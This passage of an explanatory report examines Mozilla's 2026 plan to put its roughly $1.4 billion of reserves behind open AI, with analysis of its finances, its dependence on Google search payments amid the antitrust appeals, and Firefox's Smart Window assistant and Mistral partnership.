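# Mozilla's plan to put its $1.4 billion of reserves behind mission-driven AI

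## Mozilla and what it announced in January 2026

Mozilla is a family of nonprofit-owned organisations whose main product is Firefox, a free web browser. It started in 1998 as a project to develop the Netscape browser as open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. It now also makes an email program, invests in startups and builds tools for artificial intelligence. On 27 January 2026 Mozilla said in its annual report, the State of Mozilla, that it was focusing about $1.4 billion of reserves, its brand and its staff on loosening the hold of a few large companies on AI. "Reserves" is Mozilla's word for its accumulated wealth. To challenge those companies, it wants to support what it calls a rebel alliance, a loose group of startups, developers and nonprofits in which it counts itself.

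### The organisations and who owns them

Netscape set up the original Mozilla project. When AOL, Netscape's parent company, cut back its support, the work passed to the Mozilla Foundation, a US charity founded in July 2003. Two years later the Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, a taxable company that makes Firefox and earns most of the group's income. Much of that income is royalties that search companies, mainly Google, pay for searches people make through Firefox. Thunderbird, the email program, has had its own company, MZLA Technologies, since 2020. The organisations that matter most to the AI plan are newer. Mozilla Ventures opened in late 2022, Mozilla.ai in early 2023, and the Mozilla Data Collective after that.

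| Organisation | What it does | Head in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla.org | Owns the companies and trademarks, sets strategy, allocates money | Mark Surman, president |
| Mozilla Foundation | Makes grants and runs fellowships and community programmes | Nabiha Syed, executive director |
| Mozilla Corporation | Makes Firefox | Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, chief executive |
| MZLA Technologies | Makes Thunderbird | Ryan Sipes, chief executive |
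| Mozilla Ventures | Buys small stakes in young companies | Mohamed Nanabhay, managing partner |
| Mozilla.ai | Makes open-source tools for developers who build with AI | John Dickerson, chief executive (as of July) |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Runs a platform for sharing data | EM Lewis-Jong, founder and chief executive |

The Foundation owned and controlled all the companies at the time of the January announcement, according to *Doing for AI what we did for the web*, the opening page of Mozilla's report. That changed in June 2026, when Mozilla.org, until then a small team inside the Foundation, became a separate tax-exempt charity and took over the companies and the trademarks. The Foundation still appoints most of Mozilla.org's board and includes its finances in the group accounts, as Mozilla explains on its wiki, so the Foundation keeps ultimate control. But Mozilla.org now has day-to-day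 power over money. It decides how much capital each organisation receives and pays the Foundation an annual operating grant.

Surman ran the Foundation for 15 years before he became president of the whole group, and Sipes has led Thunderbird since 2017. Several of the others are new. Syed took over the Foundation in May 2024, and Dickerson joined Mozilla.ai in 2025. Raffi Krikorian, a former engineering executive at Twitter and Uber, became Mozilla's chief technology officer late that year. Mozilla named Enzor-DeMeo to the top job at the Corporation on 16 December 2025, only six weeks before the announcement, according to Business Chief's *Can Mozilla's New CEO Make Firefox the Most Trusted Browser?* The team may still be shifting, since Mozilla's leadership page lists no head for Mozilla.ai.

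### Why Mozilla objects to concentration

Mozilla's case starts with the concentration of AI in a handful of companies. Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance*, the report's chapter on money, calls this concentration "dangerous" because it limits who can build the technology, who gains from it and who decides what it becomes. *Which future will you choose?*, another chapter, argues that a company controlling every layer AI depends on (hardware, software, data, energy and infrastructure) would shape how billions of people learn and see the world. Mozilla considers this worse than Microsoft's old dominance of web browsers, which Mozilla was founded to break.

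Mozilla's blog post *Owners, not renters* describes how concentration in AI reinforces itself. A large AI company trains its models on data that only it holds and builds applications on those models. People produce more data by using the applications, and the company trains its next model on that data. Outside developers can build on these models only as tenants, because the company can change its prices or rules at any time and the developers cannot inspect the system or take it elsewhere.

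Developers accept these terms because renting is easy, as the post acknowledges. With one request to a big provider's server, a developer gets a model, the chips to run it, safety filters, monitoring and billing, and can have a working prototype within minutes. The open alternatives are scattered across dozens of independent projects that rarely fit together. Mozilla concludes that developers are choosing convenience rather than rejecting openness, so better tools could win them back. This diagnosis is important to the plan because it makes the problem one that a mid-sized organisation can hope to fix. It applies less well to computing power. The post names access to specialised chips as the remaining choke point, and easier-to-use software would not give developers more of them.

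Mozilla is also inconsistent about how concentrated AI has become. It writes in the chapter on money that a few companies "now dominate" the full range of AI technology, but elsewhere in the report that they are still competing for control of it. It gives no figure for their share in either chapter. The milder claim is more consistent with *Owners, not renters*, where Mozilla argues that small models that run on ordinary company hardware have become very good and that the gap in ability between open and closed systems is closing fast.

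AI models range from closed to open source, depending on what their developers release. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its owner's service or a licensed partner's. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it acquires in training, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code. Meta, for example, released the weights of its Llama models but not the training data. To count as open source, an AI system must come with enough of the weights, the code and the information about the data for other people to study, change and share it. The Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, releases its OLMo models this way, including the training data.

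People disagree about how much of an AI system a developer must release to call it "open source". In 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to work on the question. Surman describes the outcome in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, a Mozilla post from August 2026. In its framework, the group treats openness as a matter of degree and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately, so a system can have open weights but closed data. The group doesn't set one correct level of openness for every system. It also holds that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone, because the safeguards and the setting in which people use the model matter as much.

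### From the first strategy work to three pillars

*Evolving Together* (Surman, 2024) dates Mozilla's interest in AI to 2019, when the Foundation moved most of its grants and advocacy to what it called trustworthy AI. In mid-2021 the group's leaders began work on a growth strategy, which produced the first proposals for Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai. Surman and Draief (2023) were already using the present plan's slogan in March 2023, when Mozilla.ai launched, in their Fortune article *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*.

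Progress was slow. In the annual report for 2024, Surman admitted that Mozilla still lacked "a real product" or enough of a foothold in AI, and still had no clear way to pay for its next era. He also acknowledged that many people no longer understood what Mozilla was. His answer was to keep the structure loose. He argued that large companies reinvent themselves by consolidating, while Mozilla would do it by spreading out and finding allies.

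Mozilla's current plan is a portfolio strategy for 2026 to 2028 with three pillars. The strategy document is dated June 2025, and Mozilla published it on 20 November of that year. Mozilla (2025) describes three phases of change: expansion in 2022 and 2023, new leaders and a new structure in 2024 and 2025, and products expected from 2026. The strategy draws on an early statement of Mozilla's purpose, in which the project was to act as a "switchboard" for thousands of contributors and gather their work in one place. The rebel alliance uses the same idea but adds startups and nonprofits to the volunteers.

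**Developer platforms.** Mozilla wants open-source AI to match the large companies' systems and eventually to beat them. It sees an opening in the software that connects models, data and other tools into a working application. It compares this gap to the one Linux distributions filled in the 1990s by packaging scattered free programs into something people could install. Mozilla.ai is to build such a platform, with investments in other companies to complement it. Because heavy computing needs favour big companies, Mozilla also wants to explore federated training with Flower, a startup it has invested in. In federated training, many machines train one model without pooling their data.

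The **consumer products** pillar covers Firefox, Thunderbird and whatever might replace them. Mozilla expected chat and voice to displace the browser and the email program, and search advertising to shrink as people put their questions to AI instead. The decline in search advertising threatens Mozilla directly because, by its own estimates, search brought in 80 to 85% of its revenue. The consumer work is therefore partly defensive. Mozilla plans to modernise its existing products, sell subscriptions and business versions, and try out new AI products under familiar names. In the November post, it promised not to force anyone to use AI in Firefox or Thunderbird.

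**Public interest AI.** Mozilla wants to work with communities, governments and philanthropists on technology that the market neglects. One example is Common Voice, a collection of voice recordings in more than 300 languages that developers can use to train speech software. Another is "sovereign" AI, systems that a country can own and control itself. The strategy shifts the Foundation's focus from the harms of technology towards building things. Mozilla would have to fund some work of this kind even without an AI plan, because it regards its charitable programmes as central to its tax-exempt status and writes that they must keep pace with its growing investment returns.

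Mozilla expects the pillars to support one another, with open tools from the first supplying parts for products in the other two. It listed a shortage of people with AI experience and a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results among its weaknesses. The most serious threat on its list is that big technology companies and China stop releasing open models and no public alternative of comparable strength appears. Mozilla wrote that this would make its strategy obsolete. None of the three pillars involves Mozilla training a model to rival the leading ones, so it depends on other developers continuing to release theirs. Some of those developers are companies whose power Mozilla wants to reduce.

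Mozilla measures progress with a double bottom line, judging an organisation by both its public mission and its financial results. It first tried this method at Mozilla Ventures, which formally considered the Mozilla Manifesto, Mozilla's statement of principles for the internet, in every investment decision throughout its first fund, as well as whether the company could succeed. The portfolio strategy extends the method to every organisation in the group and sets 2028 targets for both mission and financial results.

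### What the January report committed Mozilla to

The State of Mozilla report brought this strategy to a wider public. Mozilla presented the report as an invitation to readers to choose their future, including one in which they use no AI. Mozilla's *Where we're going, together* sets out the concrete plans for 2026. Firefox was to gain an optional AI Window and a control for switching off every AI feature, present or future. Thunderbird was to get a paid service and its own email hosting. Mozilla.ai would launch a hosted platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision. The Foundation would expand the Data Collective and start new groups of projects on AI and democracy. Mozilla's *What we're building*, the chapter on the individual organisations, gives Firefox itself as the biggest priority, rather than any of these AI projects.

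Mozilla drew attention by writing that it was "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on shifting the balance in AI. Press coverage described the plan in firmer terms. In *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI 'Rebel Alliance'*, Jungco (2026) wrote on the trade site eWeek that Mozilla "plans to deploy" the reserves in support of mission-driven AI projects. The headline and opening suggest that $1.4 billion will go to such projects, but the article later reports that Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, some 80% of it on core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird.

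Mozilla's own documents support the weaker reading. The January report contains no timetable for spending the reserves and no total for AI beyond 2026. In the portfolio strategy, the reserves back Mozilla's investment in its own organisations, which apply for money through annual plans. Mozilla has since described Mozilla.org as acting like an endowment, and institutions generally keep an endowment invested for the long term and spend only part of it each year. The money was also not new. Seven months before the announcement, the strategy already counted $1.3 billion of reserves among Mozilla's strengths because they left it unusually free to make long-term bets.

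## What the $1.4 billion is and how much of it is being spent

The $1.4 billion is the net worth of the whole Mozilla group at the end of 2024, not a fund set aside for AI. Mozilla's audited accounts for that year, which cover the Foundation and every company it owned, show net assets (what the group owned minus what it owed) of $1,405.5 million.

Mozilla's 2025 accounts do not seem to be out yet, so the 2024 figures are the best guide, although they were already a year old when Mozilla announced its plan. Mozilla is slow to publish its accounts, and in November 2025 the Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* page still listed 2023 as the latest year. Mozilla links to the 2024 accounts from its January 2026 report.

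### What the reserves consist of

| End of 2024 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Cash | 241.8 |
| Investments | 1,089.4 |
| Other assets, such as deferred taxes | 253.9 |
| Liabilities | −179.6 |
| **Net assets** | **1,405.5** |

Mozilla could spend only its cash and investments, which total about $1,331 million. Its other assets can't be spent directly. Deferred taxes, for instance, reduce future tax bills, but only if Mozilla keeps making taxable profits. Mozilla also says it has no debt, which is consistent with its $179.6 million of liabilities if it has borrowed nothing and owes only ordinary obligations such as unpaid bills.

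Of the investments, about $369 million was in government securities, $217 million in company shares, $451 million in alternatives and $52 million in other holdings. Alternatives are usually stakes in hedge funds, private equity funds and the like. Investors in such funds often have to give months of notice before they can withdraw money, and some have to wait years, but government securities and listed shares take days to sell. Adding these to the cash gives about $828 million that Mozilla could probably spend at short notice, a little under 60% of the $1.4 billion.

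Very little of this money was in AI startups. Mozilla Ventures began with a commitment of $35 million, about 2.5% of the reserves, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'*. Most of the rest was in the sort of portfolio a university or pension fund might hold.

The reserves also grew in the years before the January announcement. Mozilla reports that its assets have grown by $620 million since 2020, about five times the $125 million it put into philanthropic programmes over the same period.

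### Who holds the money

Most of the reserves belong to Mozilla's companies. The Foundation's Form 990, the return that most US charities file each year with the tax authority, covers the Foundation alone. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* page, which reproduces data from these returns, lists total assets of $123.3 million and net assets of $117.5 million, about 8% of the group's net assets, at the end of 2024. The other $1,288 million or so must be in the subsidiaries, presumably mostly in the Mozilla Corporation, which earns most of the group's income. This figure is approximate because a charity's own return and a set of group accounts treat dealings between related organisations differently.

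The Foundation by itself is a modest charity that took in $37.2 million and spent $41.2 million in 2024, a deficit of $4 million. Donations and grants made up $6.5 million of its revenue, less than a fifth. In 2023 it ran a surplus of nearly $25 million, mainly because its investment income was $37.6 million, compared with $6.8 million in 2024. Its net assets grew by about $53 million between 2020 and 2024, a small part of the growth that Mozilla reports for the whole group.

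Mozilla.org took over the companies in June 2026, and most of the reserves have been held under it since then. The Foundation's returns for 2024 and earlier describe the previous structure. But the Foundation and Mozilla.org are both charities, so the same body of law governs what they may do with the money.

US law exempts charities from income tax if they use their assets for charitable purposes. A charity has no shareholders, and the people who run it may not take its profits. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to other charitable or public purposes. It can pay its staff and directors only reasonable amounts for their work. Pay at Mozilla's taxable companies has been much higher than at the Foundation. In 2024 Mark Surman received about $611,000 from the Foundation, while one of the companies paid Mitchell Baker, who chaired the Foundation's board, $6.1 million, according to ProPublica.

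A charity may own a taxable business. The Corporation pays tax on its profits like other companies, and it can reinvest the rest or pass it to the charity that owns it. Its managers can therefore spend its money on a browser without showing that each purchase is charitable. The charity's directors must still use their control of the company for the charity's purposes and manage the charity's investments prudently. These rules allow the charity to buy shares in a startup, either as a sensible investment or because the startup advances the charity's mission, but putting most of its wealth into a few young AI companies would be much harder to defend.

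No law requires Mozilla to spend the $1.4 billion by a certain date. Private foundations, which are usually funded by one family or company, must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity. If the rule applied to all the group's cash and investments, it would require about $67 million a year. The tax authority does expect the size of a charity's programmes to be in keeping with its resources, though it sets no percentage. This is why Mozilla's strategy says its charitable work must keep pace with its investment returns.

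### Income in 2024 and the budget for 2026

Mozilla had income of $680.4 million in 2024 and expenses of $588.2 million before tax, which left a surplus of about $92 million. Royalties made up $498.2 million of the income, or 73%.

The January report gives a different figure, $658.5 million of "Firefox related income" in 2024. This must include more than royalties and other sales. According to the accounts, a single customer provided 86% of revenue from customer contracts, about $486 million, which puts the total from all customers at about $565 million. The January figure is about $93 million higher. The difference probably comes from returns on the Corporation's investments, made with money Mozilla earned from Firefox in earlier years.

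For 2026 Mozilla expects to spend about $650 million across all its organisations, about 10% more than it spent in 2024. The comparison is rough, because the budget includes investments in startups, and accountants treat the purchase of shares as an exchange of one asset for another rather than as an expense. Mozilla divides the budget in two:

- About 80%, or $520 million, is for core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird.
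- About 20%, or $130 million, is for expanding into "trustworthy, open source AI".

Mozilla says the $130 million will cover AI products and features for the public, investments in startups, tools for developers, and grants, fellowships and community programmes, but it doesn't say how much each will get. Some of the money will stay inside Mozilla, since Mozilla.ai and the other organisations in the group build many of these products and tools themselves. The startups, outside developers and nonprofits in the rebel alliance will therefore receive less than $130 million between them in 2026, and perhaps much less.

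It is also unclear where Mozilla draws the line between the two parts. An AI feature in Firefox could count as continued investment in a core product or as a new way for people to use AI. Mozilla will spend more than $130 million on AI in total if it counts such features in the larger part, but counting them in the smaller part will leave less of that money for everyone else.

### What "deploying" the reserves can mean

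Mozilla can pay for the whole plan, including the AI spending, without drawing on its reserves if its 2026 income matches that of 2024. A budget of $650 million would then leave a surplus of about $30 million before tax.

At $130 million a year, Mozilla would need almost 11 years to spend $1.4 billion, even if it paid for its AI work entirely from savings. This doesn't fit the press reports that Mozilla was "deploying roughly $1.4 billion", as CNBC put it in the passage that Slashdot quotes.

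One reason the reserves still matter to the plan is the income they earn. Customers paid Mozilla about $565 million in 2024, which is $85 million less than the 2026 budget. Another $115 million or so came from investment returns, donations and other sources. To break even, Mozilla therefore needs about $85 million from investment returns or other income. If investments had to supply all of it, Mozilla's investments and cash would need to return about 6.4% in the year, which is achievable but far from guaranteed. In a year when markets fell, Mozilla would have to draw on its capital to keep spending at this rate.

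The reserves also work as insurance, which is a real benefit even though it doesn't show up as a transfer of money to anyone. A company with $1.3 billion in cash and investments can start a product that will lose money for several years without borrowing or selling shares to outsiders who might want a different product. Mozilla seems to have had this in mind when it wrote in its strategy that the reserves leave it free to make long-term bets.

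Mozilla could go further and change what it invests in, for example by selling government securities to buy stakes in AI companies. The total value of its reserves would stay the same on the day of the purchase, so in a sense Mozilla would have deployed the money without spending it. But it would have exchanged assets it can sell in days for assets it may be unable to sell for a decade, many of which will probably end up worthless. Mozilla has published no plan to do this on a large scale.

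Losing its main source of income could still force Mozilla to spend more than it earns and draw on the reserves to cover the difference.

### The search deal with Google

Google is the default search engine in Firefox in most of the world, and it pays Mozilla a share of the advertising revenue from searches made through the browser. The accounts attribute about $486 million to one customer and record $498.2 million of royalties in total, so the customer is almost certainly Google. Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, so this comes to roughly $2.40 a year for each of them.

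Mozilla replaced Google with Yahoo as its default search engine in the United States in 2014, then went back to Google in 2017. Google uses this history to defend its agreements with Apple and Mozilla. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* describes a brief in which Google argues that the agreements were "lawful competition, not unlawful exclusion", because browser makers picked the search engine they thought best. Microsoft's Bing is the obvious alternative today, and Fortune (2024) raised the possibility of a Bing deal when the courts first put the Google payments in doubt. But TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’* (2026) reports that Mozilla's own research suggests its revenue would fall sharply if it replaced Google with Bing.

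Mozilla has known about the problem for years. In *Reinventing Mozilla*, it says it is trying to diversify its revenue because of pressure in the browser market and "potential revenue loss to Firefox". Getting revenue from more sources is also one of the financial goals in the January report. But in 2024, all customers other than the largest still paid only about $79 million together, less than a sixth of what the largest one paid.

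This dependence is awkward because Mozilla wants to reduce large technology companies' control over AI, and Google is one of those companies. Google's Gemini models compete directly with the open systems that Mozilla supports, yet most of the money for Mozilla's effort comes, in effect, from advertising that Google sells.

### Where the antitrust case stands

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in 2020 over the agreements that made it the default search engine in Firefox, Apple's Safari and Android phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. He then had to decide on remedies. In a note quoted by Fortune at the time, an analyst wrote that these could range from a cap on Google's payments to a complete ban on them.

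A ban on paying for default placement would have hit Mozilla especially hard, and Mozilla told the court so. In a May 2025 brief, Mozilla (2025) asked for remedies that would promote competition in search without harming competition among browsers. Mehta largely agreed. His September 2025 order bars Google for six years from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but Google may still pay to be the default. According to TechCentral.ie, Mehta reasoned that a ban could backfire because browser makers might keep Google as the default anyway and get nothing for it, or take money from search engines he considered worse.

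The first of these outcomes would be the most perverse for Mozilla. Google would keep its traffic from Firefox and save almost half a billion dollars a year, while Firefox, one of the few independent browsers, would lose most of its income.

The order also requires Google to share some data about users' searches with qualified competitors and to supply them with search results and advertisements. This could help Mozilla in the long run, because stronger rivals might pay more for a place in Firefox. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google had still not had to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). The committee overseeing the process had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for which companies qualify. In October the two sides were still disputing the details in the trial court, where Google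 accused the government of going beyond what Mehta had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice of its appeal in January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026), Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, complained that the court had discounted testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they featured Google because of its quality. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding or, failing that, to cancel the requirements to share data and search results. It repeated its case against the finding in October (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

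The government's appeal is the one that threatens Mozilla. In July the enforcers asked the court to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). They also want Google to sell Chrome. Economic Liberties, an advocacy group that supports the tougher remedies, says in its statement *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that 38 state attorneys general are on the Justice Department's side. The states argue that Google built its wealth illegally and can now use it to keep its position. Without a ban on paying to be the default, they told the court in October, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google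 From Paying To Be Default*.

Mozilla answered the enforcers with its own brief in August. It says it takes no side in the wider case, but it asks the court to uphold Mehta's decision on payments. It argues that the remedies already deal with the effects of Google's conduct without "eliminating multiple distributors", in the words of the summary in MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026). Mozilla warned that a ban could force it and other independent browser makers out of the market, which would deprive people of a browser that puts privacy first and give the largest technology companies still more power over the internet.

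Mozilla has a financial interest in this argument, and the research on Bing is its own. Still, Mehta heard the evidence and accepted that a ban would have serious consequences for companies like Mozilla, and the brief return from Yahoo to Google supports the same conclusion. The suggestion that Mozilla would have to leave the browser market is weaker. With more than $1.3 billion in cash and investments, it could keep Firefox going for some time, though it might reasonably decide that a browser without search income was a poor use of a charity's savings.

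Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, have proposed a compromise in which the court would cap Google's payments instead of banning them. *Pay for Half*, by Alissa Cooper and a group of economists and competition experts, argues that this would open at least half of the market to rivals, including new AI companies, while letting browser makers keep some of their revenue. The effect on Mozilla would depend on whether those rivals paid for the searches that Google could no longer buy.

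The case will run into 2027 at least. Economic Liberties expected a panel of three judges to hear it early that year, with a possible further appeal to the Supreme Court. The Justice Department and Google have since asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even then, the judges would need time to write a decision, so a ban is very unlikely to affect Mozilla's income for 2026. Mehta's order allows the payments, so Mozilla would lose them by court order only if the enforcers win on this point. It could also lose some of them without a ruling if fewer people use Firefox or if users take their questions to AI chatbots.

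### How long the reserves would last without Google

If Google's payments stopped and nothing replaced them, Mozilla's income would fall by about $486 million, from $680.4 million to about $194 million. A budget of $650 million would then exceed income by about $456 million a year. Mozilla's $1,331 million of cash and investments would cover that gap for about 2.9 years.

The calculation assumes that Mozilla keeps spending $650 million a year, that all its other income stays at the 2024 level, and that it can sell every investment for the value in its accounts. It also ignores tax and the $180 million of liabilities. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic, since Mozilla would surely cut its spending and Bing or another search engine would pay something to be the default. Others are too optimistic. For instance, Mozilla would earn less investment income as it sold its investments. If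 the $115 million of income from sources other than customers shrank in step with the reserves, the money would run out after about 2.7 years.

The result changes a good deal with the size of the loss and with Mozilla's response to it:

| Case | Yearly gap | How long the money lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Income stays at the 2024 level | none ($30 million surplus) | no draw needed |
| Mozilla loses half of Google's payments | $213 million | 6.3 years |
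| Mozilla loses all of them | $456 million | 2.9 years |
| Mozilla loses all of them and can sell only its government securities and shares | $456 million | 1.8 years |
| Mozilla loses all of them and cancels the AI part of its budget | $326 million | 4.1 years |

A fall of just over 6% in Google's payments would wipe out Mozilla's $30 million surplus, and after that it would need to start drawing on its reserves. If Google stopped paying altogether, Mozilla would have to cut spending by 70% to balance its budget. Cancelling every AI project would fall far short of that and would make the reserves last only a little over a year longer, because the core products take most of the money.

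The prospect of a ban also gives Mozilla a good reason to keep its reserves. Moving money into startups or grants would leave less to keep Firefox running if the payments stop, and stakes in young companies would be among the hardest assets to sell. Until the appeals court rules, Mozilla can't easily promise the same $1.4 billion to both purposes.

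## Firefox and Thunderbird, which take four fifths of the budget

Mozilla budgeted about $520 million for core products in 2026, most of it for products that existed long before its AI plan. It hasn't published how it splits the money between Firefox and Thunderbird, or how much of it pays for AI. Its plans suggest that AI is a small part of the work on Firefox, although it is the part users argue about.

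### What the money buys

A browser runs code from every website its user visits, so it needs constant maintenance. Firefox 159, released in late October 2026, closed 167 security holes, 108 of which Mozilla rated high risk, according to Schäfer's *Mozilla Firefox 159*. Mozilla also develops its own browser engine, Gecko, which turns a website's code into a page on the screen. According to Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026), Gecko is the only major engine developed outside Google and Apple. Companies that build their browsers on Google's engine, as Microsoft does, get most of this work free.

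Most of Firefox's planned features are ordinary ones for a browser. *See what's next for Firefox*, Mozilla's public roadmap, last updated on 7 October 2026, lists 32 planned items under productivity, privacy, AI, access and speed. Only four are in the AI group, and three of those are for Smart Window, Firefox's AI assistant. The other 28 include PDF editing, a free VPN for iPhones and a power-saving mode, though a few, such as on-device translation, also rely on AI models. These counts are a poor measure of cost, because one assistant may need more engineers than ten small improvements.

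Mozilla is also trying to sell Firefox to organisations. On 12 October it introduced Firefox Enterprise, which adds a management console that organisations can run on their own servers. IT staff can use the console to control how data passes through the browser and how employees use AI. Mozilla is aiming the product partly at European institutions that want to depend on fewer technology suppliers.

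### How Smart Window works

Mozilla first showed Smart Window in November 2025, as a concept called AI Window. It is a separate type of browser window with a built-in assistant that can summarise a page, compare products across several tabs or find something the user read last week. *Smart Window*, an August 2026 post by Mozilla, says the company broadened the design beyond chat because testers increasingly used the assistant for everyday browsing. In September, Smart Window was still a desktop beta, available in the US, Canada and, from Firefox 155, France.

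Nothing changes for people who keep using ordinary windows. For those who try it, according to Mozilla's *Get started with Smart Window* and Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, it works like this:

1. The user signs in with a Mozilla account and opens a Smart Window from the menu.
2. Firefox asks the user to pick one of three AI models, labelled Fast, Flexible and Personalized. More advanced users can connect a model of their own.
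3. The user decides whether Firefox may create "memories", which are short notes about their interests based on their chats and browsing.
4. When the user types something, a small model on the computer works out whether it calls for a chat or a web search.
5. For a chat, Firefox combines the question with any relevant memories and browsing context. This can include the current page, other tabs the user has selected and pages from the browsing history.
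6. Firefox sends all of this to a Mozilla server, which forwards it to the provider running the model and passes back the answer. If the model lacks the information, Mozilla sends a query to Exa, a search company, and the assistant draws on the pages Exa finds.

The provider receives the request from Mozilla's internet address, not the user's, and Mozilla says neither company stores the chat. Firefox keeps past chats on the user's computer. The assistant has no access to private windows, saved passwords, payment details or files. This protects people better than pasting a page into a chatbot under their own name, but they still have to trust Mozilla and its partners, because the contents of a prompt can identify someone and users can't check that a company has deleted it.

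Memories require more data than a single question does. To create them, Firefox sends browsing and chat history, including history from ordinary windows, to a Mozilla server. According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, the company keeps none of this data after processing and has filters to help prevent memories about sensitive subjects such as health and finance. Users can refuse memories altogether. But a reviewer for It's FOSS, a Linux news site, found the options to learn from chats and from browsing across Firefox already ticked during set-up, so someone who clicks through quickly could accidentally turn on the most intrusive part of an otherwise opt-in product.

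People who connect their own model bypass Mozilla's server when they chat, although Mozilla warns that Smart Window may then not work as expected.

The assistant can group or close tabs on request, but it can't press buttons on websites, make purchases or book flights. Firefox 159 began adding a command that has it watch a page and notify the user when, for example, a price falls. Mozilla is also working on letting it fill in forms. There is little independent evidence of how well any of this works. Downes (2026), in *Mozilla and Mistral*, reports that he asked the assistant who had written the page he was viewing and got the wrong answer, but that was a single question.

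Smart Window could also hurt Mozilla's income if it became popular. When Firefox treats a query as a search, it sends the query to the user's search engine, usually Google, which can earn Mozilla royalties. A question that the assistant answers in a chat presumably earns nothing. Running the models also costs money, which is partly why Mozilla sets a daily limit on chats.

### Whose models Firefox offers

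Firefox gives people two ways to use other companies' AI, Smart Window and an older sidebar. In the sidebar, users can open a chatbot they already use, under its provider's terms. The sidebar chatbots can't see the user's browsing history or open tabs.

| Company | Model in Smart Window | Chatbot in the sidebar |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Flash-Lite | Gemini |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120B, until September 2026 | ChatGPT |
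| Anthropic | None | Claude |
| Microsoft | None | Copilot |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 4, since September 2026 | Le Chat |

Mozilla may be dropping Copilot. Its list in February included Copilot, but the list in its 2 September post, *AI on your terms*, does not.

Firefox offers chatbots from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which helps these companies reach more people even though Mozilla wants to loosen their hold on AI. Mozilla argues that users who can switch between providers are harder to lock in. If Firefox left out the most popular chatbots, it would probably lose more users than OpenAI would. Including them is therefore reasonable for a browser with a small market share, but it does little to strengthen the open alternatives.

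Smart Window relies more on open models. Gemini is closed, but the Qwen, gpt-oss and Mistral models are all open-weight, so Mozilla could have a company other than the developer run them. According to Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*, its engineers test models on browser tasks such as summarising pages and comparing products, check how they handle harmful content, and consider their running costs. Mozilla can change the selection at any time.

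Users may not notice whose model they are choosing. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) found in March that the selection screen showed only labels such as "Personalized", and the model names were in the settings. The It's FOSS reviewer picked Personalized without realising that the model came from OpenAI, then switched to Alibaba's model. If Mozilla wants people to choose between AI companies, the names should be on the first screen.

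### The Mistral partnership

On 16 September 2026 Mozilla announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI company that releases open-weight models. Mistral Small 4 became available in Smart Window in the US and Canada, and Mozilla opened the beta to users in France with support for French (Mozilla, 2026). Users can still pick other models. Mistral says it has agreed not to keep any data from the chats, and that it expected the UK and Germany to follow later in the year.

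Mistral Small 4, which has 119 billion parameters, replaced OpenAI's gpt-oss as the model labeled Personalized, according to Rudra (2026), *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*. Rudra also writes that the other models are still available, but it is unclear whether these include gpt-oss. They probably don't, since Mozilla's product page, *Built for getting stuff done*, still lists three models. Mistral's model has also become the recommended option in the US and Canada, according to Belfiore (2026), *Firefox lance son assistant IA en français, une première en Europe*.

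Mistral mostly sells to businesses, so it gains access to consumers without building a browser. Mozilla gets a model it chose partly for its performance in several languages, which it needs as it expands in Europe. Mozilla can also point to a European partner when arguing for alternatives to the largest American companies.

Neither Mozilla nor Mistral has said whether one pays the other. Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox, and Mistral could in principle pay for its recommended place in the same way. But Mozilla is at least as likely to be paying Mistral for computing. Mozilla already used a smaller Mistral model to summarise web pages in Firefox on iPhones, and chose it partly because of its price of $0.10 per million tokens, according to *Mozilla Reveals Why It Picked Mistral-Small to Power Firefox's Shake to Summarize*. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words,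 that a model reads and writes.

Running an assistant at that price would be cheap by Mozilla's standards. If ten million people each asked ten questions a day, and each question and answer used 5,000 tokens, Mozilla would pay about $18 million a year, or 3.5% of the core budget. Mistral Small 4 may well cost more, and the estimate excludes the cost of the engineers who build the product. Even so, Mozilla could probably offer Smart Window to a lot of people without taking much from the rest of the browser.

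### Switching AI off

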